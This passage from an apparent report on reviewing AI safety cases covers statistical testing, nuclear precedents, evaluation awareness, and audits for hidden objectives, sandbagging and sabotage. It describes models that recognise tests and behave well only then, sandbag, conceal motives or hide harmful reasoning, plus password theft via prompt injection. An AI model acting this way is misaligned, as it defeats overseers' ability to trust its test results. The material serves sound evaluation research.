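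The first case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. In nine pages of diagrams, one reader marked 15 fallacies and the other marked 18. Only four of these were the same, so together they marked 29 different ones. That count is slightly misleading, because one weak inference recurred throughout the case and one reader stopped marking it after the first few times. If that inference counts once, the readers found 15 different flaws between them, and both found only one of those.

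| Safety case | Length reviewed | Reader A | Reader B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Swiss radioactive waste store | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic control across Europe | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The agreed totals count a flaw once if both readers found it, and leave out one complaint about the waste store that the readers later withdrew.

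Many of the flaws were visible in the structure of the arguments. In the first case, four statements supported a claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training was any good. In the third case, both readers noticed that the argument treated each region's airspace separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region.

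Greenwell and colleagues suggest that Reader A found more kinds of fallacies because he had more training in logic and argument. With only two readers, the study offers weak support for the idea that people can learn to judge evidence. The low overlap between the two readers' findings is a stronger reason not to rely on a single reviewer. The study can't show how many flaws both readers missed, or which flaws mattered, because it examined the form of the arguments and not the safety of the systems. The researchers planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether their list of 33 fallacies helped reviewers.

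One item on that list, "arguing from ignorance", fits the office assistant well. It means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of the claim. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception when people have searched thoroughly enough for contrary evidence. A logician can see that the exception matters, but judging whether 50 tasks were a thorough enough search requires knowledge of the subject.

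The researchers also left malicious fallacies off the list because they assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate attempts to deceive. BAE Systems deliberately kept silent about the open Nimrod hazards, which is a reason to be careful with that assumption. A reviewer who checks only the structure of an argument is unlikely to notice when a company leaves something out on purpose and keeps the rest consistent.

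### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues mention air traffic control safety cases of more than 500 pages that refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may check its presentation and neglect its content. In November 2025, Yu's group reported an experiment on whether language models could help with the review.

They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published cases: two for car software, one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against each of the four stages in the standard, five times with each of three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was, following guidelines agreed with a colleague.

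The models did much better with step-by-step instructions. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 1.95 (lower is better), when given both instructions and an example review. GPT-4o had the worst, 3.59, when given neither. The models were generally better at checking structure than at criticising the argument. With instructions and an example, DeepSeek-R1's reviews averaged 1.9 for usefulness on structural errors but 3.0 on criticism of the argument. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed a similar gap, while Gemini's reviews were about equally weak on both.

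The models made clerical mistakes even when judging form. They usually found at least half of the duplicate labels in a case, but not always all of them. Gemini reported that two claims about the painkiller pump lacked support when only one did, apparently because both were labelled "G3". The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. Yu and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 means complete agreement and values around zero mean about as much agreement as chance would produce. The values ranged from -0.16 to 0.15.

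The models did worst when a case referred to outside documents that the researchers couldn't supply, and they wrongly reported many of these references as problems. A human reviewer who saw only the argument might do the same. No public set of correct reviews exists for comparison, so the study can't show what share of the real flaws the models found. All four models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but they would still need the missing documents.

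### Should reviewers look for hazards themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection to safety cases. She argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to think it is. She wants reviewers to do their own search for hazards.

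The office assistant shows why this might matter. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument will ask whether the 50 tasks were the right ones, while one who starts by asking how an office assistant could harm a company might think of a malicious web page that tricks the assistant into sending out passwords. This danger isn't in the developer's argument, so a reviewer could repair every step of the argument without coming across it.

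Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since whoever writes a safety case is arguing for the system. They think competent outside reviewers are a good defence but tend to be involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They therefore want the search for problems to be part of the case from the start. The writers record defeaters as they find them, much as engineers record hazards in a hazard log, and weigh each piece of evidence against the opposite claim. A separate team can also write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false, which is easier because one strong defeater is enough.

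This is a good answer to the complaint that a safety case gives people no reason to look for bad news, but it is less certain that people follow the advice. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and often found partial safety cases with no defeaters. Engineers may have dealt with their doubts without writing them down, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes as common. A signatory who reads the finished case can't tell whether someone resolved a doubt in conversation or nobody thought of it. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves wrote in 2020 that they had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are in practice.

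Countercases also answer only part of Leveson's objection. A team that argues against "the assistant cannot attack a network" will look for ways it can, and may never consider stolen passwords. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest arguing for several related top claims as well, such as safe operation in a different environment, but thinking of the right claims takes knowledge of the technology and of how similar systems have failed.

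British assessors already have guidance that partly does what Leveson wants. Under the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), whoever plans an assessment must first understand the system, its surroundings and its safety implications. The planner then decides how closely to examine the case by judging how much harm the system could do and how likely the case is to contain serious errors. The Working Group warns against basing this decision on the risk stated in the safety case, because a case with major errors may record a large risk as small.

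## What can test results show someone who does not know how a model was built?

Anyone with access to a finished model can run it and count how often it misbehaves, and a signatory with no engineering background can check the arithmetic. It is harder to judge what the results show. A test that finds no misbehavior can be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on how the developer trained the model and whether the model could tell it was being tested.

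### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the developer of the office assistant wants to claim that fewer than one in 1,000 malicious web pages will trick it into sending out a password. The testers show it such pages and record a failure whenever it sends the password. If the assistant fails on a single page with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

If p were exactly 0.001, the assistant would pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean passes would be weak evidence that p is any lower. It would pass 2,995 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. A developer who sees 2,995 passes and no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. For a general confidence level C, the developer needs enough tests to satisfy

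(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, which is the same as n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.0001 and C = 0.99, this means dividing −4.6052 by −0.000100005, which gives 46,050 tests after rounding up.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
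| below 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The model has to pass every test in the table. At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the claimed probability of failure, so claiming a probability ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

The British nuclear regulator, ONR, uses the same arithmetic for the software that protects nuclear plants. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, says that showing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. About 7,000 give 50% confidence, which ONR accepts only for a best estimate in a model of the plant's overall risk.

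"95% confidence" means that an assistant with a failure probability of 0.001 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. The probability that the assistant is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the signatory had reason to believe before the tests.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula gives the right answer only under four assumptions:

- the tests are representative of what the system will meet in use;
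- the tests are independent of each other;
- the system in use is the same as the system in the tests;
- the system behaves the same way whether or not it is in a test.

ONR wants testers to draw their tests at random, with each kind of situation appearing as often as it would in real operation. Engineers can do this fairly well for a reactor because they know what kinds of disturbance it is likely to meet. The office assistant faces attackers, who do not choose web pages at random. Even if only one page in 10,000 succeeded in stealing a password, an attacker who tried 10,000 different pages would have about a 63% chance of stealing at least one.

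Tests can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. If the testers wrote 30 malicious pages and had a program reword each one a hundred times, they have 3,000 results but perhaps not much more evidence than 30 tests would give. ONR also wants the system to start every test in an identical state, and restricts this kind of testing to systems that respond to separate demands. A chatbot that begins each conversation afresh comes close to meeting these conditions, but an agent that keeps notes from one week to the next does not.

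Someone also has to decide whether each test was a pass, which ONR warns can be difficult even for nuclear software. A leaked password is easy to spot, but AI developers often use another program to judge whether an answer was harmful. If that program misses half of the failures, 2,995 clean results support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.002, rather than 0.001.

A new round of training or a new set of tools produces a different system, so the count of passed tests should start again. When nuclear software fails a test, the company has to correct it and test the revised version. A signatory who sees only the final version's tests can still be misled about how that version was chosen. Suppose an AI agent produces forty versions of the assistant, each with a true failure probability of 0.001, and runs 2,995 tests on each. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing every test,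 but there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the forty will. A report on that version would look the same as a report from a developer who had made only one version.

ONR's conditions do not include the fourth assumption, that the system behaves the same way in and out of tests. Shutdown software that receives the same signals in a test as in an emergency should respond the same way. But the prompts used to test a language model may differ from real users' messages in ways the model can detect.

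### Why testing runs out

Even perfect tests cannot support a claim of very rare failure, because the tests would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight control system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers who tested one copy until it failed would expect to wait about 1.14 million years, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies side by side.

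Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing enough, because the bugs that often cause failures are found early and the rare ones take much longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, and extended the trend to the reliability that an aircraft needs. For one of the programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take 340,000 years.

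AI developers have some advantages over aircraft engineers in testing. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once and test many tasks faster than users would supply them. Butler and Finelli allow for faster testing. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach their aircraft target in about 1.3 years. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. This is likely to be a problem for AI too, since a model can take seconds to write a plan for a chemistry experiment that a chemist would need an afternoon to assess.

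Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no information, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving another billion.

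An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more from the same test results. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. That belief must come from something other than the tests, such as the design or how engineers produced the system.

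The rest of Littlewood and Strigini's paper weakens this argument for design knowledge. One possible source of such a belief is a company's record of success with the same development method. If nobody knows anything else about the method, the probability that it will succeed again after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a developer whose last five models all turned out to be safe, the probability that the next one will be safe is six in seven, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because each new product differs from the last. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they think the improvement is not dramatic. Knowledge of the design process therefore cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion either.

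Some AI applications need very low failure rates. A model that handled ten million requests a day and failed once in every 10,000 would fail a thousand times daily. This may be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a set of usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

ONR regards 1 in 10,000 as the best failure probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. The protection system at Sizewell B had to reach 1 in 10 million. Its designers combined two systems, typically rated at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and relied on the argument that the secondary one was simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether engineers may multiply the figures for two complex computer systems in this way. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that defeats one program is probably a hard one, and so is more likely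 to defeat the other. An AI developer who uses a second language model to watch the first should expect the same problem, but could make the argument more easily for a simple barrier, such as a missing network connection.

### How much a pass is worth

A signatory usually has some opinion about a model's safety before seeing a test result, and needs to know how far the result should change that opinion. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the model is safe by its probability if the model is unsafe.

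In an invented example, a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.99. An unsafe model that cannot recognise the test passes with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99 / 0.2 = 4.95. An unsafe model that can recognise the test behaves well during it and passes with probability 0.9, so the ratio is only 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1.

Before the test, the signatory thinks the model is 80% likely to be safe, or odds of 4 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. If the model could not have recognised the test, the odds rise to 19.8 to 1, or about 95%. If it could have, they rise to 4.4 to 1, or only about 81%. A signatory who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should use the average pass rate for an unsafe model, 0.55, which gives about 88%.

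Repeating the test may not help. Two independent passes by a model that cannot recognise the tests would raise the 80% to about 99%. But if an unsafe model can recognise both tests by the same clue, it will almost certainly pass the second after passing the first, so the second pass adds almost no evidence. For the same reason, 2,995 clean results may be of little use if the model recognised every test.

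Bad results usually lose less of their value as evidence than good ones do when a model can recognise the test. In the same example, a safe model fails 1% of the time, and an unsafe one fails 80% of the time, or 10% if it can recognise the test. A failure would reduce the signatory's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to about 5%, or to about 29% if an unsafe model could recognise the test. Either should be enough to stop a release. Some failures are weaker evidence of danger, however. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that it is in a simulation where its actions harm nobody.

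The signatory cannot get the 0.2 or the 0.9 from the test result. A developer could estimate these numbers by deliberately training unsafe models and giving them the test, but somebody would first have to judge what kinds of unsafe model the real training might have produced.

### How well models recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute published one of the latest measurements of it in September 2026.

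The researchers collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Some were conversations and others were longer tasks in which a model used tools, mostly for programming. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered closed questions about them, such as whether an exchange came from a test suite or a live product. For each model, the researchers chose up to five questions from a list of 20, looking for the combination that best brought out its ability to tell evaluations from real use. A transcript's score was the share of questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

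The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families that Li and colleagues tested. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's, while four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. If this trend continues, a signatory should expect later models to recognise tests more often.

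The figures depend on how researchers produce them. In a separate experiment, six models judged real-use transcripts from all six. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although ideally it would explain none, and all the judges rated Claude's transcripts the most like real use. Using a fixed set of questions instead of questions chosen for a particular model could also lower that model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues conclude that such choices can matter more than the differences between the models, so a signatory shouldn't give much weight to a developer's claim that its model scores slightly lower than a rival's.

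A high AUROC for telling tests from real use doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly and treat the answers as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers, which would produce a reassuringly low score. The real-use transcripts came from public collections and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

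Other researchers look for models that mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are a lower limit on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. There is also some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. In several experiments, researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to awareness.

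*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a new model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. An evaluator can make that decision by reading transcripts, with little or no design knowledge. The decision showed good judgement of evidence, but it left the developer without an answer about whether the model was misaligned.

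### Which facts about training change the result

A signatory can weigh a test result without knowing everything about the model's training. A few facts matter much more than the rest, most obviously whether the training data included the test or something like it. Published tests and their answers circulate on the web, where developers collect much of their data. A search of the data can often find exact copies, but similar tests are harder to deal with. If the developer trained the office assistant on thousands of invented malicious web pages, a pass on another invented page shows mainly that the training worked on pages of that kind. The training may well have made the assistant safer against real attacks too, but the test can't show how much.

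A signatory can rule out memorised answers by asking outsiders to write new tests after training has finished. But the new tests may still resemble the old ones, and the model may still recognise them as tests.

Outsiders have much more difficulty finding out whether the developer penalised a model during training for bad reasoning it wrote down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of harmful plans. If the developer penalised a model whenever such plans appeared, the model may have learned to avoid making them, or only to avoid writing them down.

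Suppose a safe model's reasoning looks clean with probability 0.98, and an unsafe model's looks clean with probability 0.3 without any penalty. Clean reasoning then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 and raises the signatory's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to about 93%. If the penalty has raised the unsafe model's probability to 0.9, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the signatory's confidence rises only to about 81%, even though the transcripts could be identical in both cases.

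Remarks about being in a test also become rarer if training discourages them, whether or not the model can still tell that it is being tested. A developer may introduce such a penalty by accident, for example if the program that scores the model's answers is also given its reasoning. The design team might not know unless someone had checked the code.

Developers often want to use test results from an earlier model, so it also matters how much the new one differs. Littlewood and Strigini say that evidence from earlier products can mislead if there are too few of them or if the new product has an important feature that none of them had. They note that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Nuclear practice deals with this strictly. If a company regenerates safety software with a new version of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine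 instructions, ONR expects it to retest all of the software unless the company can show that the instructions haven't changed.

Under an equally strict rule for AI, almost no test result would carry over to a model's next version, because even a short round of extra training can change a vast number of weights. That rule is probably too strict, since an assistant given a little more practice with spreadsheets is likely to treat malicious web pages much as it did before. But someone who knows how the model was trained has to confirm that the extra training was that minor.

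The number of versions the developer tried also belongs on this list. A colleague could answer all of these questions fairly briefly, which is encouraging for divided competence. Full replacement looks less promising, because test results alone will rarely answer them. The list is probably incomplete, and a new training method could add a question nobody has thought of.

### How nuclear companies approve smart devices

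British nuclear companies face a similar problem when they buy smart devices. These are instruments or components, such as pressure sensors or relays, with a built-in microprocessor or programmed chip that the user can configure slightly but not reprogram. Manufacturers usually make them for general industry, and they regard the details of the software as trade secrets, so a company that wants to use one in a safety system starts with little knowledge of its design.

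ONR does not let the company rely on testing alone. It asks for two kinds of evidence:

- "production excellence" is evidence that the manufacturer specified, designed, built and tested the device well, by the standards appropriate to its importance for safety;
- "independent confidence building" is a searching examination of the finished device by people independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods.

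Strong evidence from either the production process or the independent checks may reduce how much the company needs from the other, but ONR wants both to be sound. If the independent checks find many faults, the company has to correct them and also go back to the production process to find out whether similar errors are hidden elsewhere.

For the most important devices, ONR also expects a suitably qualified and experienced person to judge whether the independent checks are adequate when taken together. This person must not have carried out those checks. The job is close to that of an AI signatory chosen for skill in judging evidence, and it shows that such a role can exist in a strict safety regime. But this person works on a case that already contains evidence of how the manufacturer produced the device.

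ONR inspectors observed a similar chain of checks at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. The chain began with an assessment of how a manufacturer had produced a smart device in the highest safety class. The responsible designer was auditing that assessment, the licensee was overseeing the designer, and the inspectors were watching by video (ONR, 2021). Although the people at the top were judging other people's judgement, someone at the bottom had examined how the manufacturer worked.

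Production evidence is often incomplete, and ONR sets out what the company should do when it is. For a minor gap, other evidence may be enough. If the manufacturer had no formal training programme for its engineers, for instance, the company might review their qualifications instead. A larger gap needs a "compensating activity" aimed at that particular weakness. The manufacturer might have to improve its design documents so that a reader can trace each requirement through to the finished product. This is acceptable only if the original work was sound and just poorly documented. The company may not count the same check both as compensation for a gap and as independent confidence building.

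Source code is often difficult to obtain. ONR expects companies to make reasonable efforts to get it for every device, and what happens if they fail depends on what the device has to do. In the lowest safety class, where companies claim failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, a device may be acceptable without the code if the company carries out a wider range of other checks, such as extra testing. In the middle class, where claims go down to 1 in 1,000, statistical testing may be an appropriate substitute if every reasonable attempt to get the code has failed. For the highest class, ONR treats rigorous analysis of the source code as established good practice, and its example of suitable evidence also includes statistical testing.

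This is a precedent for letting testing make up for missing design knowledge, but only when the company makes modest claims about the device. It does not support signing the most demanding claims on test results alone. Even the existing arrangements are hard to operate. *COTS computer-based devices* (Rousse, 2025) describes the approval of commercial devices as a continuing challenge for British nuclear companies, with open research questions.

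An AI model is a harder case than a pressure sensor because ONR's approach takes advantage of smart devices doing relatively simple things, and a language model may do almost anything a user can describe. Trade secrecy, though, should matter less for a signatory who works for the developer, because the developer owns whatever production evidence exists. But an AI agent may have done the work without leaving a usable explanation, and a compensating activity can't document the reasons for a choice if nobody had any.

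Independent checkers can also read a smart device's source code and work out much of what it will do, but they cannot do this with a model's weights. The closest equivalent is interpretability, which so far explains only part of what a model computes.

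## Can interpretability results replace knowledge of how a model was built?

An AI agent that builds a model may leave no usable record of its choices, but anyone with access to the weights can still study the model's internals. If researchers could reliably find hidden objectives and suppressed skills that way, a signatory would have less need for the training records. Researchers test this mostly by planting problems in models and asking investigators to find them. The investigators have found many of these problems, but more often by examining a model's behaviour or training data than by examining its internals.

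### What a signatory might see

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer until the last layer produces the next word. A probe is a small program that predicts some property from these numbers. To build a lie detector for the office assistant, the developer could collect a few thousand lies and honest answers, record the activations for each, and train a probe to tell the lies from the honest answers.

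A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Another language model usually labels each feature from passages that activate it. A signatory might read that a feature labelled "network intrusion" was active while the assistant failed a test task, which would suggest that the assistant had identified what the task was about.

Probes and autoencoders only read a model's activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does. Steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to them, such as the difference between typical activations for honest and dishonest answers. Activation patching swaps in activations from a different prompt. If the assistant starts completing network attacks after researchers remove one pattern, that pattern was probably helping to suppress the skill.

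Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding.

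A competent reader would ask similar questions about any of these findings:

| | Probe | Autoencoder feature | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Would a reader of the text do as well? | Does the label add anything to the transcript? | Does a random change of the same size have the same effect? |
| Controls | Does harmless text, such as odd grammar, set it off? | Does the label fit passages that the labeller didn't see? | Does the change disturb unrelated answers too? |
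| Cause | Does the model use what the probe detects? | Does the behaviour change when researchers switch the feature off? | Does the pattern drive the behaviour in normal use, or only when researchers add it? |
| Coverage | Which kinds of lie did the training examples include? | How much of the activity do the features leave out? | How many prompts and behaviours did the researchers try? |
| Misses | How many planted lies get past it? | How often do investigators who have the features miss a planted problem? | How often does the change fail to expose a planted problem? |

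When a detector with access to a model's internals scores well, most of that score may be achievable from the model's text alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four language models and scored them by AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma, a detector that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91, and full access to the internals added 0.08. For Mistral, the text alone gave 0.78 and the internals added 0.21.

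A probe's alarms are also less reliable when the problem is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 answers will include 100 lies. The probe will catch 90 of them and also flag 999 honest answers, so about 92% of its alarms will be false.

Interventions give better evidence about causes, but they can also mislead. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty, and this often produced false confessions of misalignment.

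### The search for a hidden objective

Several later tests build on an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then tried to find the objective.

Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Goyal and colleagues describe the losing team as limited to API access, meaning it could only send prompts and read the answers, so it also lacked the weights. Comparing the teams therefore can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Anthropic, which has since used the game again, reports that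 some interpretability tools did enable auditors to win, but they worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to its training data.

Training data is part of design knowledge, so these wins do not show that interpretability results can fully replace that knowledge. They do suggest that people who had no part in building a model can recover an important fact about it if they can search its training data. That would make divided competence more practical. A developer whose staff have lost track of what an AI agent did might recover some design knowledge in the same way, if the agent kept the data.

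*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 report from Anthropic, describes a version of the game played by an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The investigator won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

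In the 2026 version of its test, Anthropic also tested auditors who didn't have the training data. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, all because of one hidden motive. Auditors with natural language autoencoders identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

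Anthropic's method is a clear improvement on earlier ones, but a clean audit at this success rate is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the audit finds a hidden motive 15% of the time when there is one, and never raises a false alarm. An unsafe model then passes 85% of the time and a safe one always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.18. A signatory who was 80% confident that the model was safe should be about 82% confident after a pass. With the 42% success rate of the pooled investigators, who could also analyse data, that would rise to about 87%. Finding a hidden motive is much stronger evidence, provided that someone can confirm it.

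### Models trained to underperform

A model "sandbags" when it hides what it can do, much as the office assistant gave up on network attacks it could carry out. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether skilled investigators could detect this. A red team trained five models. Two did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three performed as well as they could. The red team could also add distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

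A blue team of three or four people tried to identify which models were sandbagging. They could study the models' outputs and internals but did not know how the red team had trained them. A signatory who relied on interpretability results instead of knowledge of how a model was built would be in much the same position. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. If they had flagged none, they would have classified three correctly.

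The blue team went wrong mainly by relying on transcripts and prompting, where the distracting habits made honest models look suspicious. Probes for deception did better, correctly flagging one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the team found it hard to decide how far to trust them. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The autoencoders showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that using them would have won the game.

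In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The red team was trying to win, so its models may have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. One blue team is also too few to give a reliable error rate. The result is still some evidence against full replacement, because the blue team consisted of specialists who probably had more time than most signatories will get. The findings on removing sandbagging are more encouraging than those on detecting it. A developer can train a model on a few correct answers and test it again without first proving that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues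 warn that this may work less well on models that learned to sandbag on their own.

Careful readers have done much better with models that don't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. Software put all five through simulated tasks, scored the transcripts and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then identified all five correctly within two hours.

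The software's reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores. In one of these transcripts, a model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, which the overall summary had left out. The researcher's success is good evidence that skill in judging evidence is valuable, though the researcher was examining the models' behaviour rather than their internals.

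### Training affects what investigators find

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had also been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour each time.

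Using chat alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that used another language model to write many passages for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. No tool that read or changed activations did as well. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, and steering towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the target's false confessions led the investigator to pursue problems that didn't exist.

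Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed towards regulation and criticism of government. Two of the tools that generated prompts did better still, with 15 of 16.

How Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models made a large difference to the investigator's success rate. Some models had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker kind of training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger kind.

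This is a serious obstacle to replacing design knowledge with interpretability. To judge how much to trust a clean audit, a signatory needs to know how often the audit misses a real problem, and that depends on how the developer trained the model. If the audit never raised false alarms, a clean result would lift the signatory's confidence from 80% to about 89% at the higher success rate, but only to about 84% at the lower one. Someone who knows how the model was trained has to advise on which figure is closer. Even that person may be unsure, because nobody knows which of these planted problems most resembles one that might arise in a real model.

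### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers often resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals, so it would be useful to know whether other resources could replace that access. Goyal and colleagues varied auditors' access to internals, the number of queries they could make to the model, and their computing power. The auditors were all small neural networks rather than people, trained for each task and with between about 500 and 200,000 adjustable numbers.

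In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. The classifier's outputs already contain this information, so more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to internals did. In another, the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the classifier's final prediction did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction and all the internal layers raised its AUROC by about 0.19 on average.

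In the lie-detection task, most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the score on average. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90. More data could therefore make up for much of the missing access to internal layers, but on average not all of it.

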